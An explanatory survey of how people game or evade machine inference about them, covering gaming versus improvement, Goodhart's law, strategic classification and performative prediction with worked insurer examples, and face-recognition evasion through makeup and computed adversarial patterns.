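# How People Evade and Game Machine Inference, and What This Does to the Data

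## How machines infer facts about people, and when people can interfere

Machine inference about people uses software to estimate something hidden about a person from what a sensor or database can record. Police forces use it to identify faces, lenders to predict who will repay, employers to rank applicants, and social media companies to work out what a user would like to see next. People often know or suspect this, and some of them change what they show. They paint their faces to avoid being recognised by cameras, rehearse for automated interviews, or click on things they do not care about. The organisations that run the systems then adjust in response.

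The *target trait* is the hidden fact that a system tries to infer, such as a person's identity, honesty or likelihood of repaying a loan. A *cue* is any observable feature that the system uses as evidence of the trait. Organisations rely on cues because they cannot observe the trait directly. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018), a law article on how people manipulate scoring systems, points out that this holds even for something as concrete as drunk driving, because a breath test measures alcohol, which is a close proxy for impairment, rather than impairment itself. The only way to avoid using cues is to treat everyone alike, for instance with a lottery or a queue.

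### One inference from start to finish

Suppose a health insurer offers cheaper cover to healthy customers who wear a fitness tracker. The target trait is health. A motion sensor in the tracker registers wrist movements, and its software counts some of them as steps. The daily step count is a cue. The insurer uses a model, a formula fitted to the records of past customers, to combine the step count with other cues, such as heart rate and food purchases, into a score from 0 to 100. It then uses a threshold of 70 to turn the score into a decision. Customers who score 70 or above get the discount, and those who score lower pay the full price even if they are healthy.

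Every link in that chain is an approximation. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, separate three of them. The recorded data stand in for what the person did, as wrist movements stand in for walking. The model's output stands in for the outcome the designers chose to predict, which for an insurer might be next year's medical claims. That outcome stands in for what the designers care about, such as health, and claims are an imperfect guide to health because people who never see a doctor file few of them.

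People exploit the gap between cue and trait. In Bambauer and Zarsky's version of the example, a customer who starts to exercise and eat well raises both her score and her health. This is *improvement*, because the trait changes and the cue changes with it. A customer who buys carrots without eating them, and straps the tracker to his dog while he watches television, is *gaming*, because he changes the cue but not the trait. Bambauer and Zarsky use "gaming" neutrally, for motives ranging from parasitic to noble, but only for deliberate acts. The *manipulation cost* is the money, effort or discomfort that gaming takes, which is close to zero for a man who already owns an energetic dog.

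The difference matters because the same rise in step counts can make the discount a better or worse indicator of health. Suppose an insurer has a hundred customers, forty of them healthy, and that 36 of the healthy customers and 6 of the others initially qualify for the discount. Healthy people then receive 86% of the discounts. Now twenty of the unhealthy customers who missed the threshold raise their step counts enough to qualify. If they do this by putting their trackers on dogs, 36 of the 62 people who get the discount are healthy, or 58%. If they take up walking and become healthy, the figure is 56 out of 62, or 90%. The step counts could be identical in both cases. The insurer would find out which had happened only later, from medical claims, and might never find out.

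### Five things a person can do to a cue

A *countermeasure* is any change in behaviour, appearance or data that a person makes to alter what a system infers. It helps to sort countermeasures by how they affect the cue.

A person can block a cue so that the sensor gets no usable reading, for example by wearing the tracker too loosely for its heart-rate light to work or by covering part of their face in front of a camera. They can control it by holding down a response that would otherwise show. Breathing slowly before a heart-rate reading is a mild case, and people who take lie-detector tests attempt harder ones. They can raise it by pushing it towards the value that scores well, as the dog does. They can withhold it by leaving no record, for example by switching off a location-tracking device before visiting a casino. Finally, they can mix the true cue with false data, as when a family shares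 one tracker and the record doesn't describe any one of them.

Unlike the other methods, blocking and withholding leave a gap in the data, which can itself be used as a cue. Bambauer and Zarsky describe a university that asks applicants for demographic information and lets them decline to state it. If white applicants tend to decline because they expect to gain nothing from answering, the admissions office learns to treat "decline to state" as "white". A minority applicant who declined only for privacy then loses out. An insurer could likewise treat missing days of tracker data as a cue.

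### Moves and countermoves

Bambauer and Zarsky's own classification divides tactics into four types. *Avoidance* means staying out of the system's reach. *Altered conduct* means changing one's behavior to improve a cue that the system still records correctly. *Altered input* means falsifying the record, as with untrue income on a tax return. *Obfuscation*, a term they take from Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum, means adding misleading information to confuse the people collecting the data. The types can overlap. Bambauer and Zarsky concede that using a dog to log steps for an insurer could count as altered conduct, because the steps really happened, or as altered input, because the insurer assumes that the customer took them.

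Bambauer and Zarsky's most detailed case is a set of police guidelines from Operation Pipeline, a project to catch drug couriers on American interstate highways. The guidelines told officers to look for a driver alone in the car with a single key on the ring, fast-food bags and an air freshener. A drug ring that learns the list can route its drivers around the patrolled stretches, or tell them to tidy the car and carry more keys. Bambauer and Zarsky suggest that a bolder ring might send out cars without drugs that fit the profile, or pay a petrol station to hand out free air fresheners. The police can respond by changing the list, patrolling bridges, which are hard to avoid, and using sniffer dogs, which can smell some drugs even if the courier no longer fits the profile.

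Designers of automated systems have a similar repertoire. They can:

- keep the model secret, or make it harder for outsiders to probe;
- add more cues, or some randomness, so that no single change does much;
- change the model often;
- collect the same information again from other sources;
- shift weight to cues that people cannot easily alter, such as education or postcode.

Several of these come with machine learning anyway, so Bambauer and Zarsky expect them to be tried first. Tracker manufacturers have already improved their pedometers in response to users who put the devices on pets or machines. The better pedometers also counted fewer false steps.

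On balance, they expect gaming to make inferences less accurate, and they doubt that countermoves will fully restore accuracy. In the worst case, a score reflects almost nothing but a person's willingness to game. They allow a rare exception, where finding the loophole is itself evidence of talent that the system had missed. But they describe their project as a taxonomy and argue from examples, several of them imagined. The examples establish that the moves exist, but not how often people make them or how often they work.

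### Why gaming may be rarer than designers claim

Cofone and Strandburg, also legal scholars, think the danger of gaming is overstated. They criticize tax authorities, police departments and credit bureaus that refuse to explain their systems by saying that people would game them. They argue that harmful gaming is possible only in a narrow range of situations and offer three tests for identifying those situations.

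How easily people can game an inference depends partly on how closely the cue is tied to the trait. Suppose a software company screens applicants by whether they subscribe to computer magazines. Anyone can pass by buying a subscription, but good grades in software engineering courses are much harder to get without learning the subject. Signalling theory, the branch of game theory about how people convey facts that others cannot check, explains the difference. A cue is informative when it is easy to acquire for people who have the trait and hard for people who lack it. If it is equally hard for everyone, either everyone acquires it or people acquire it for reasons unrelated to the trait. An employer learns nothing from an employee's promise to work hard if promoted, because making the promise takes no effort. She learns more from several weeks of visibly hard work, although the employee may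 still slack off once he has the job.

The next test is how easily people can alter the cue. A short applicant for a shelf-stacking job can't game the system by learning that the employer prefers tall people. Other cues can be changed in principle, but changing them is impractical. Police might spot a drug courier because he buys last-minute tickets with cash. He could book two weeks ahead with a credit card, but his business may require him to buy late and pay cash. Cofone and Strandburg add that machine-learning models usually combine many cues in complicated ways. How hard such a model is to game therefore depends on how hard it is to change a whole set of cues together in the right direction, not just the easiest one.

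The last test is whether the alteration makes the decision worse, which it often does not. A person who starts to pay on time after learning that lenders reward punctual payment has probably become a better borrower. More controversially, Cofone and Strandburg argue that even deception can correct an error. They imagine a parole system that is meant to keep violent people in prison but predicts rearrest for any offence. A prisoner who is not violent, but is likely to be rearrested over drugs, lies about her addiction and is released, which is the right decision even though the prediction behind it is wrong. Similarly, a keen swimmer who takes few steps might put his fitness tracker on his dog to get the insurance discount he deserves, and the insurer would be no worse informed about who is healthy.

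They apply these tests to Bambauer and Zarsky's four tactics and find that only altered conduct poses a serious general threat. They consider obfuscation too expensive in most settings. Avoidance works where enforcement is patchy, but people who want a loan or a job have to submit to the assessment. Altered input fails when the organisation gets its data from third parties or checks its accuracy.

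This argument is persuasive for a parole board that works from court records, but it fits the tracker badly because the customer wears the sensor and so produces the data himself. The step count fails all three tests: it is loosely tied to health, a customer can change it by putting the tracker on a dog, and gaming it usually gets the wrong person a discount. Cofone and Strandburg also ask only whether *disclosure* would make people game more. They note that some cues are so obviously relevant that nobody needs to be told about them. Everyone in a step-counting scheme knows that steps count, so disclosure may add little gaming to what already happens. They also grant that gaming matters more when decisions are automated. An interviewer may notice that every applicant has started to wear a suit and give it less weight, but an unmodified model always returns the same output for the same input,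 and one model may replace many interviewers.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement about cues that fail under pressure comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy to control inflation. That amount can be measured in several ways, and each bank picked the measure that had until then tracked national income most steadily. Goodhart recalls in *Competition and credit control* (2015) that the Bank of England stopped directly controlling bank lending in May 1971 and turned to interest rates and market operations. By 1972 its equations for predicting how much money people would want to hold were "spectacularly wrong", according to the historian Needham in *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s* (2011).

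By 1975 such relationships had broken down in many countries. Charles Goodhart, who was then an adviser at the Bank of England, writes in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) that an oil shock and a property crash could explain some of the failure. But he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that a steady pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a humorous aside and based it on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known form, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

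The original wording of Goodhart's law is broader than the popular one, and it doesn't require anyone to cheat. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives an example in which wedding ring sales in one year might predict births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry and have children without rings. The correlation was real, but it depended on the arrangements in force when someone collected the data. The insurer's step counts have the same problem if its model dates from a period when nobody was paid for walking.

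Goodhart's law is a loose prediction because "tend to collapse" doesn't specify how fast or under what conditions. Cofone and Strandburg's tests are one attempt to specify the conditions. Another approach is to build people's reactions into the model from the start. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) do this in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* for the case where training data are clean and people later manipulate the cues at a known cost.

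### Aligned to a signal

A system is aligned to a signal when its designers have built it to agree with a recordable quantity that stands in for what they want. An insurer wants to know who is healthy, but its model is fitted to past claims and takes step counts as input, so health affects the output only as far as it shows up in those two records. Designers of a recommendation system likewise train it on clicks in order to give people what they want. The distinction matters in practice only when the signal and the trait stop moving together, because the system's output then continues to track the signal.

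Signal loss is a fall in how much a cue reveals about a trait, caused by people's reactions to the cue's use. When a system reads a cue well, people have a reason to change it, and their changed behaviour becomes data for the next version. If most of the change is gaming, the next version learns from a worse signal. If most of it is real improvement in the trait, or if faking is too difficult or expensive, the signal may hold or even get stronger. It is an empirical question which of these happens for which cues, and whether progress in inference speeds up signal loss or outpaces it.

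## The mathematics of a rule that people respond to

Goodhart's law leaves open how much of a cue's value is lost once people respond to the rule that uses it, and whether an institution can limit the loss. Computer scientists and economists have studied both questions with small mathematical models. In these models, an institution picks a rule for turning cues into decisions, and people change their cues in response. The modeller then calculates how accurate the decisions are.

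### Setting a threshold that people will try to reach

*Strategic classification* is the study of prediction rules whose subjects know the rule and change their cues in response. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard model. It opens with the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. A school could use the number of books at home to choose its pupils, but parents who know this can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

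Hardt and colleagues treat this as a game in which the school moves first by publishing a rule it has to stick to. Each family then changes its book count only if admission is worth more than it would cost to qualify. The school knows these costs, so it can work out how families will react before it publishes the rule. It wants to admit the children it would have picked from the original book counts.

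Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, admission is worth $200 to every family, and a book costs $10. A family will then buy up to 19 books to get in, but not 20. If the school publishes a threshold of 101, every family with at least 82 books will reach it. If it publishes a threshold of 120, a family with 101 books will buy 19 and get in, while a family with 100 would have to spend the full $200 and won't bother. The higher threshold admits exactly the children the school wanted, even though many families game it, but some of those children get in only after their parents have spent $190 on books.

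The trick works because the cost has a simple form. Hardt and colleagues call a cost *separable* if it equals an amount that depends only on the profile a person ends up with, minus an amount that depends only on the profile they started with. Buying books fits this description. With separable costs, the school only has to choose one number, a threshold on how expensive a profile is to reach. Hardt and colleagues prove that an algorithm can quickly find a nearly optimal threshold from a sample of past pupils. For costs in general, they prove that no fast algorithm can always get close to the best rule unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

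Hardt and colleagues also tried the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They scored each of 15 features by how much a spammer would lose by changing it. Deleting a link, for instance, defeats the purpose of the spam, while a spammer loses almost nothing by adding words. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers gamed only a little, and even when the assumed scores were somewhat wrong. But they computed the spammers' reactions from a formula whose values they call "rather arbitrary", so the test shows that the method tolerates errors in the formula, not that real spammers behave as the formula predicts.

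In this game, buying books doesn't change a child's prospects, so every response counts as gaming. Later work also allows for improvement. Podimata (2025) surveys the field in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* and calls the features that permit improvement causal and the rest proxies. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, go further and let people choose the behaviour that the institution is trying to detect, such as whether to comply with a regulation, so the share who comply depends on the rule. The calculations below assume pure gaming, which is the harder case for the institution.

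### Rules that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a broader class of problems. A prediction is *performative* if using it changes the data the model is later applied to. Gaming is one way this can happen, but there are others. A bank that thinks a borrower is risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts also change which roads people take.

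In ordinary machine learning, the dataset is fixed, and the best model is the one that fits it with the least error. When people respond to the model, each model produces its own data, and "best" can mean two things. The *best rule* has the lowest error on the data that it produces itself. A *stable rule* fits the data it produces at least as well as any other rule would fit that same data. An institution that retrains a stable rule on this data gets the same rule back, but a different rule might have had a lower error on the data it would have produced.

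Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias shifts towards whatever a forecaster predicts. Suppose that without a forecast, coin A lands heads 70% of the time and coin B 30%. For every percentage point that the forecast departs from 50%, the coin's chance of heads moves a fifth of a point in the same direction. A forecast of 75% for A and 25% for B is stable, because it turns out to be exactly right. But a forecast of 83% and 17% has a lower average squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188. Coin A now lands heads about 77% of the time, so the forecast is too extreme by more than six points. The error still falls because the coins have become more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

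Strategic classification is a special case of this framework. The rule that Hardt and colleagues want the school to publish is the best rule in Perdomo and colleagues' sense. The stable rule is one that the school would have no reason to revise after seeing a year of applications. In the coin example, the best rule gives more weight to the available information than the stable rule does, but with gaming it usually gives less.

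### When some people are better at gaming than others

In the school example, every family paid the same price for books, so the school could predict exactly how many each would be willing to buy. If some families could get books for $5, they would buy up to 39, and some that started with 81 would reach the threshold of 120. The school couldn't tell them from families that started with 101 and paid full price.

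In *Muddled Information*, the economists Frankel and Kartik (2019) model people who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which determines how easily they can do more. The institution judging them sees only a cue that combines the two. As the reward for a high cue rises, the cue reveals more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. In a companion paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), the same economists examine how an institution should respond.

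A version of their model can be solved by hand. Return to the health insurer that gives discounts for step counts, and suppose that it now makes the discount rise smoothly with the count. Each customer has a level of health θ, with mean 0 and variance 1. Without any gaming, the step count x would equal θ exactly. A customer who games adds an amount m, so that

x = θ + m.

The insurer's estimate of health, which sets the discount, is βx plus a constant. The weight β is how strongly the estimate responds to steps. A customer therefore gains β for each unit added to x. Gaming costs m²/(2γ), where γ is the customer's gaming ability, so each extra unit is more trouble than the one before. The customer keeps going until the next unit costs as much as it brings in, which happens at

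m = βγ.

Doubling the weight doubles the gaming. Let gaming ability, γ, be unrelated to health and have variance 2. For example, two thirds of the customers might have a gaming ability of 1, and the other third, who own energetic dogs, a gaming ability of 4.

Suppose the insurer fitted its model before it offered any discount. In those data steps match health perfectly, so it sets β = 1. Once the discount is offered, ordinary customers add 1 to their counts and dog owners add 4, an average of 2. The insurer sees that counts have risen and adjusts the constant to subtract 2 from everyone. This naive rule underestimates ordinary customers' health by 1 and overestimates dog owners' health by 2, so its average squared error is (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 4) = 2. The error would have been only 1 if the insurer had ignored step counts and given everyone the same discount.

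For any weight, the error is

(1 − β)² + 2β⁴.

The first part arises because a weight below 1 responds too little to real differences in health. The second is the error from unequal gaming. A higher β makes people game more, and the insurer then multiplies the gamed count by the same β, so the effect of gaming grows with β² and its square with β⁴. Only the variance of γ matters here, so any other mix of customers with variance 2 would produce the same errors.

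The stable weight is the one the insurer would get back if it refitted its model to the gamed data. An ordinary regression of health on steps gives the weight 1/(1 + 2β²), so stability requires β(1 + 2β²) = 1. The solution is β ≈ 0.59, with an error of about 0.41. This is far below the naive rule's error, but the lowest possible error is 0.375, at β = 0.5.

The insurer can improve on a rule that fits its own data perfectly, because putting less weight on the cue reduces gaming. Frankel and Kartik split the error into two parts, one from information that the cue no longer contains and one from information that it contains but the institution fails to use. At the stable weight the second part is zero, and the whole error of 0.41 comes from information that gaming has destroyed. At β = 0.5 customers game less, and the first part falls to 0.33. The insurer now underuses the data, which adds 0.04,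 but the total error is still lower, at 0.37. Frankel and Kartik prove that whenever a stable rule in their model puts a positive weight on the cue, the best rule puts a smaller weight on it.

To get this benefit, the insurer has to commit to its rule in advance and keep it even when its data seem to favor a different one. After a year at β = 0.5, a regression will show that a weight of 0.67 fits better. If the insurer could switch without anyone noticing, its error would fall to 0.33. But customers notice and start to game more, and the error rises to 0.51. Competition makes commitment harder. Frankel and Kartik point out that a single bank among many can't reduce gaming much by using credit scores less, so it would only put itself at a disadvantage. They expect such a market to end up at the stable rule, and suggest that a government or a group of firms acting together might do better.

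If everyone has the same gaming ability, no information is lost. If every customer has γ = 2, for example, then at β = 1 they all add 2 to their counts, the insurer subtracts 2, and its estimates are perfect. Each customer has spent effort worth 1 to end up where they started. Frankel and Kartik note that most of Hennessy and Goodhart's analysis of machine learning concerns this kind of case, where manipulation does no harm to accuracy once the institution allows for it properly. The amount of gaming is therefore a poor guide to the damage, which depends on how unequally people game.

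In the insurer's case, gaming ability accounts for a third of the variation in step counts at β = 0.5 and two thirds at β = 1. As the stakes rise further, this share approaches Bambauer and Zarsky's worst case, a score that reflects little except willingness to game. Other users of the cue can also increase the share. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik show that revealing people's actions to additional observers can make those actions less informative to existing observers. If employers also began to look at step counts, customers would have more reason to inflate them, and the insurer's data could get worse without any change in its own rule.

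The result depends on what the institution wants to know and on who is good at gaming. If a college cares enough about the ability to prepare for a test, which students need for their courses, the advice to underweight the test can reverse. Gaming ability may also be correlated with the trait being measured, either negatively or positively. Sellers who buy fake reviews may cut corners on their products, while students with access to test coaching have often had better schooling too. When the correlation is strongly negative, the stable rule can be nearly worthless even though a rule fixed in advance would be almost perfect. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) make the same complaint about research on performative prediction, which had concentrated on finding stable rules even though these can be far from the best ones.

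### What happens when the institution keeps retraining

Institutions rarely solve equations for the best weight. When their predictions get worse, they usually collect new data and refit the model. For the insurer, each refit replaces β with 1/(1 + 2β²). The table starts with the naive rule. The third column gives the error the insurer would expect from the data it just fitted, and the last column gives the error after customers react.

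| Round | Weight β | Expected error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

The weight alternates between values above and below 0.59. After the first round, the insurer sees badly gamed data and cuts the weight to 0.33. Customers then have little reason to game, so the next batch of data looks clean and the insurer raises the weight to 0.82, which brings the gaming back.

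The expected error is misleading throughout. It is low when the data come from a period of weak incentives, just before the insurer raises the weight too far. When it is high, the next rule performs better than expected. An analyst who judged each model by its fit to the latest data would be most confident in rounds 1, 3 and 5, the three worst.

The swings shrink slowly. Near the stable weight, each round moves the insurer's weight to the opposite side, about 82% as far away as before. If the insurer retrains once a year, it needs almost two decades to come within 0.01 of the stable weight, and the rule it settles on is slightly worse than the ones it used in rounds 4 and 6.

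With a greater spread of gaming ability, retraining never settles. Close to the stable weight, a small error in β produces an error in the opposite direction that is 2(1 − β) times as large. The swings shrink only if this multiple is below 1, so the stable weight has to be above 0.5. When the variance of γ is 4, the stable weight is exactly 0.5, because 0.5 × (1 + 4 × 0.25) = 1. With any larger variance it is below 0.5, and an insurer that starts near it drifts away. At a variance of 6.25, for example, retraining ends up alternating between weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The error is 2.6 in years when the weight is 0.8 and 0.65 in years when it is 0.2, so the insurer would do better to ignore the step counts every other year.

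Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Retraining converges if the measure of error is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough around its minimum, and if the data don't shift too much when the rule changes a little. If either condition fails, retraining may never settle. When both hold, and the error also doesn't change too sharply with the data, the stable rule is close to the best one. They tested the theorem on a simulated lender, using records of 18,357 borrowers and letting applicants change three of ten features, including their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when these features were hard to change, but diverged when they were easy to change. As in the spam test, the borrowers' records were real, but a formula generated their reactions.

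Changing the rule less at each step can help it settle, but not always. If the insurer in the case with variance 6.25 moves only halfway to the newly fitted weight each time, the weight goes from 1 to 0.57, then 0.45, and practically reaches the stable value of 0.446 one round later. But Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender that made one small adjustment per round, and its rule still failed to settle when applicants could change their features very easily. Smaller changes also lead to the stable rule at best, so the insurer would still put more weight on step counts than it should.

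### Whether people know the rule and respond well to it

So far we have assumed that every customer knows β exactly and calculates the right amount of gaming. Podimata writes that most of the field makes both assumptions, and that the first is "far from the truth". People adapt to decision rules but rarely know them fully. Researchers have proposed several models of partial information, but none has become standard.

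Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, tested the second assumption on its own. They asked 100 participants recruited online to advise a relative applying to college. An AI system would predict the applicant's chances from either two features, a résumé and a cover letter, or four, with an interview and a LinkedIn profile added. A bar chart showed each participant the true weight the rule gave every feature. The participant then divided ten hours of preparation among the features. Each of the first four hours spent on a feature raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5 points, and each further hour by 1 point.

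A careful person can find a correct answer to the task. When one of two features matters much more, the applicant should spend eight hours on it and two on the other, because a ninth hour would add only 1 point to the important feature, while a first hour adds 5 to the minor one. When the features had similar weights, 35 of 52 participants found a best answer. Only 6 of 48 did when the weights were unequal, and only 1 of 24 did with four features of unequal weight.

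When the weights were unequal, participants gave the most important feature too little time and the least important too much. The shortfall for the most important feature averaged 2.1 hours when there were two features and 4.1 hours when there were four. In the hardest version, 18 of the 24 participants spent time on the LinkedIn profile, although the best strategy was to spend none there. Some may have overestimated its importance, and others may have disliked leaving any feature untouched. When two features mattered equally, participants tended to favour the one with the lower starting score.

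This is good evidence that people respond badly to a complicated rule on their first try, but weaker evidence about people with a loan or a job at stake. The participants were advising an imaginary relative in a survey that took about five and a half minutes, and the authors report hourly pay but no bonus for a good answer. Participants had one attempt and nobody to copy. Real applicants can hire a coach or learn from earlier applicants, though unlike the participants, they seldom get a bar chart of the weights.

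Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that an institution can be better or worse off when people game its rule clumsily rather than perfectly. Someone who misjudges the weights may give up because the threshold looks out of reach, stop short of it, or put in more effort than necessary. If most of those who fall short are qualified, while unqualified people overshoot and get in, the institution would have been better off with applicants who gamed perfectly.

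Suppose all the insurer's customers have the same gaming ability, γ = 2, but two thirds of them think the weight is half its true value and the rest think it is double. The first group will add β to their counts and the second 4β. Ordinary customers and dog owners added these same amounts before, so the insurer's errors are the same. Unequal beliefs about the rule make the cue less reliable, just as unequal ability does. A rule that everyone understands equally well may therefore do less harm than one that some people understand better than others, even though people game the first one more.

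*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an institution prepares for perfectly rational people and meets ordinary ones. It uses three biases from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk: people weigh losses more heavily than gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and exaggerate small chances. The paper shows that these biases can lead to two kinds of failure. *Over-defence* means guarding against gaming that doesn't take place. If the school raises its threshold to 120 books and a family with 110 never thinks of buying more, the school turns away a child it wanted. *Under-defence* means failing to guard against people who do more to game the rule than a rational person would. A family with 90 books might panic and spend $300 on an admission worth $200. Under a single threshold, the harm comes from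 families like this one, who would not have bought books if they were rational, and not from families that would have qualified anyway but bought more than they needed.

The conclusion that models assuming rational behavior go wrong is sound but limited. Lv and colleagues built the biases into their simulated applicants, drawing on general research into choices about money and risk, so their experiments can't show how common either failure is. As recent evidence that people depart from the rational assumption, Lv and colleagues cite only two studies of strategic manipulation, one of which is Ebrahimi and colleagues' survey.

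An institution may want to hide its rule, because people who know the rule can game it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) was an early attempt to model this, with people who have to estimate the rule from whatever data they can observe. Hardt and colleagues had already warned that secrecy is hard to maintain, because rules leak and outsiders can learn a lot about a rule by watching who gets accepted. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, find that secrecy can also backfire. In their model, people don't know the current rule but do know earlier ones, as university applicants know past cutoff scores. They respond to an average of the old rules that gives recent years more weight.

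In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the institution's mistakes. One multiplier depends on how long people remember past rules. If each year's rule counts for 90% as much as the one after it, the multiplier is 10. The other is the largest number of different starting profiles that people can turn into the same final profile. It arises because people who guess the rule wrong change their cues to no purpose. The institution sees only the altered profile and can't tell which starting profile it came from, so it learns less from each mistake. These limits are for the most awkward possible sequence of applicants, and an ordinary year could go much better, but they show that secrecy isn't always the safe choice.

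*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) approaches the question from law and reaches much the same conclusion as Cofone and Strandburg, that institutions can usually reveal a good deal about a system without inviting gaming. Its conditions for harmful gaming resemble their tests, but it lists separately the condition that the person must gain more from the change than it costs them, which is the comparison Hardt and colleagues make.

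Both the insurer's calculations and Perdomo and colleagues' theorems also assume that the cost of gaming stays fixed, so that the same rule always produces the same data. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, argue that the rule used this year changes the cost of gaming next year. When American colleges made admission tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, which made scores cheaper to improve, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. In simulations based partly on real admissions data, a college that planned for such shifts made more errors in the first year but fewer overall, partly because its early choices made later gaming more expensive.

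All these models need an estimate of how much effort or money it takes people to change their cues, and most just assume one. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes one attempt to estimate such a model from the behavior of phone users in a field experiment in Kenya.

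## Makeup, clothing and altered photos against cameras

People who walk past a street camera usually don't know what software it runs, or whether it runs any, whereas the insurer's customers in the last section knew that steps counted and by how much. The target trait is normally identity, which nobody can improve through effort, so almost every disguise against a camera counts as gaming in Bambauer and Zarsky's neutral sense. Many disguises work very well against the software they were designed to fool, but are much less certain to work against a different system, or the same system after an update.

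### Finding a face and naming it

A facial recognition system starts with a *detector*, which draws a box around anything in the picture that looks like a face. The system then finds a few landmarks, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, and uses them to rotate, scale and crop the face into a standard position. Next, a *recogniser*, usually a neural network, converts the cropped face into a list of numbers, often 512 of them. Two photos of the same person should produce similar lists, so the system compares faces by calculating how similar their lists are.

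*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) defines two uses of that comparison. In *verification*, the system checks whether two photos show the same person, as a phone does before it unlocks. It accepts the face if the similarity score is above a threshold. In *identification*, it looks for the closest match to a new photo in a *gallery*, a database of photos with names attached. The gallery might come from passports or social media.

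A recogniser can only process a face that the detector has found. A disguise must therefore either hide the face from the detector or change the list of numbers that the recogniser computes from it. Detectors and recognisers are separate programs with different weaknesses, so a disguise that defeats one may not affect the other.

### CV Dazzle

The best-known disguise against face detection began in 2010 as a master's thesis by the artist Adam Harvey at New York University. Harvey explains in *CV Dazzle* that he targeted the Viola-Jones detector, which was then very widely used. The detector scores each region of a picture in 20 to 25 stages, based on where a face is normally light and dark. It relies heavily on the dark areas around the eyes, the bridge of the nose, the shadow under the nose and the symmetry of the face.

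Harvey used makeup and hair to reverse that arrangement. His models wore light colours on dark skin or dark colours on light skin, with hair across the bridge of the nose or over one eye. He tested five looks against four versions of the detector and blocked it in 19 of the 20 combinations. The tests used still photographs, posed and lit much like passport pictures. He warns that overhead light moves the shadows and changes the result.

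The early looks no longer work because security systems dropped Viola-Jones between about 2013 and 2016 and moved to neural networks, which don't depend on the same few patches of light and dark. Harvey has advised against looks 1 to 5 since 2016, and in 2020 he designed two new ones meant to break up the geometry of the face instead. He complains that people who say CV Dazzle has failed have usually tried an old pattern on a new algorithm, or tested it against recognition when he had designed it against detection. He sees CV Dazzle as a technique whose patterns have to change with the algorithm, as military camouflage changes with the terrain. That is a fair defence of the idea, but it doesn't help a wearer much, because nobody tells her when the algorithm has changed.

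### Computing a pattern for an unknown camera

Harvey could work out which features Viola-Jones relied on and paint over them. A modern recogniser has millions of internal settings and no short list of features to cover, so designers use a computer to search for its weak points. The result is an *adversarial pattern*, which is computed to make a particular model err.

Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, wanted patterns that ordinary people could paint on their faces, so they allowed only stripes and chevrons. A few numbers set each pattern's width, angle and colours. Their program starts with random values, lays the pattern over photos of many different people at 40% opacity, and has a recogniser compare each painted face with another photo of the same person. It then calculates how a small change in each number would affect the similarity score and adjusts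 all the numbers to lower that score. The program repeats this up to 500 times and keeps the pattern that the recogniser performed worst on.

That calculation needs access to the inside of the model. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, needed only the model's scores. They started with a blank patch for the forehead, tried adding grey blobs at random, kept whichever blob lowered the similarity score most, and repeated the process with that blob in place. This took between 10,000 and 20,000 queries.

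A designer who doesn't know which model a camera uses has to practise on a public one and hope for *transfer*, meaning that a pattern built against one model also works against another. Transfer is common but uneven. In digital tests by Borsukiewicz and colleagues, a chevron pattern built on one version of FaceNet, an older recogniser, cut that model's accuracy from 97% to under 1%. The same pattern cut the accuracy of TransFace, which uses a newer type of network called a transformer, to 36%. But the best chevron built on a model trained on synthetic faces left TransFace at 85%. A wearer who can't test her pattern on the real system can't know how well it will transfer.

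### Paint on real faces

Borsukiewicz and colleagues painted 20 people's faces and took 1,120 photos of them, in five poses and at two distances. They photographed each person with no paint, with a random pattern and with two computed patterns. Painting took five to ten minutes per pattern. They then tested how accurately ten face recognisers matched photos of the same person. Average accuracy was 0.995 on unpainted faces, 0.949 with the random pattern and 0.802 with the best computed one.

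| Recogniser | No paint | Random pattern | Best pattern | Best pattern, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (VGGFace2 data) | 0.995 | 0.908 | 0.487 | 0.162 |
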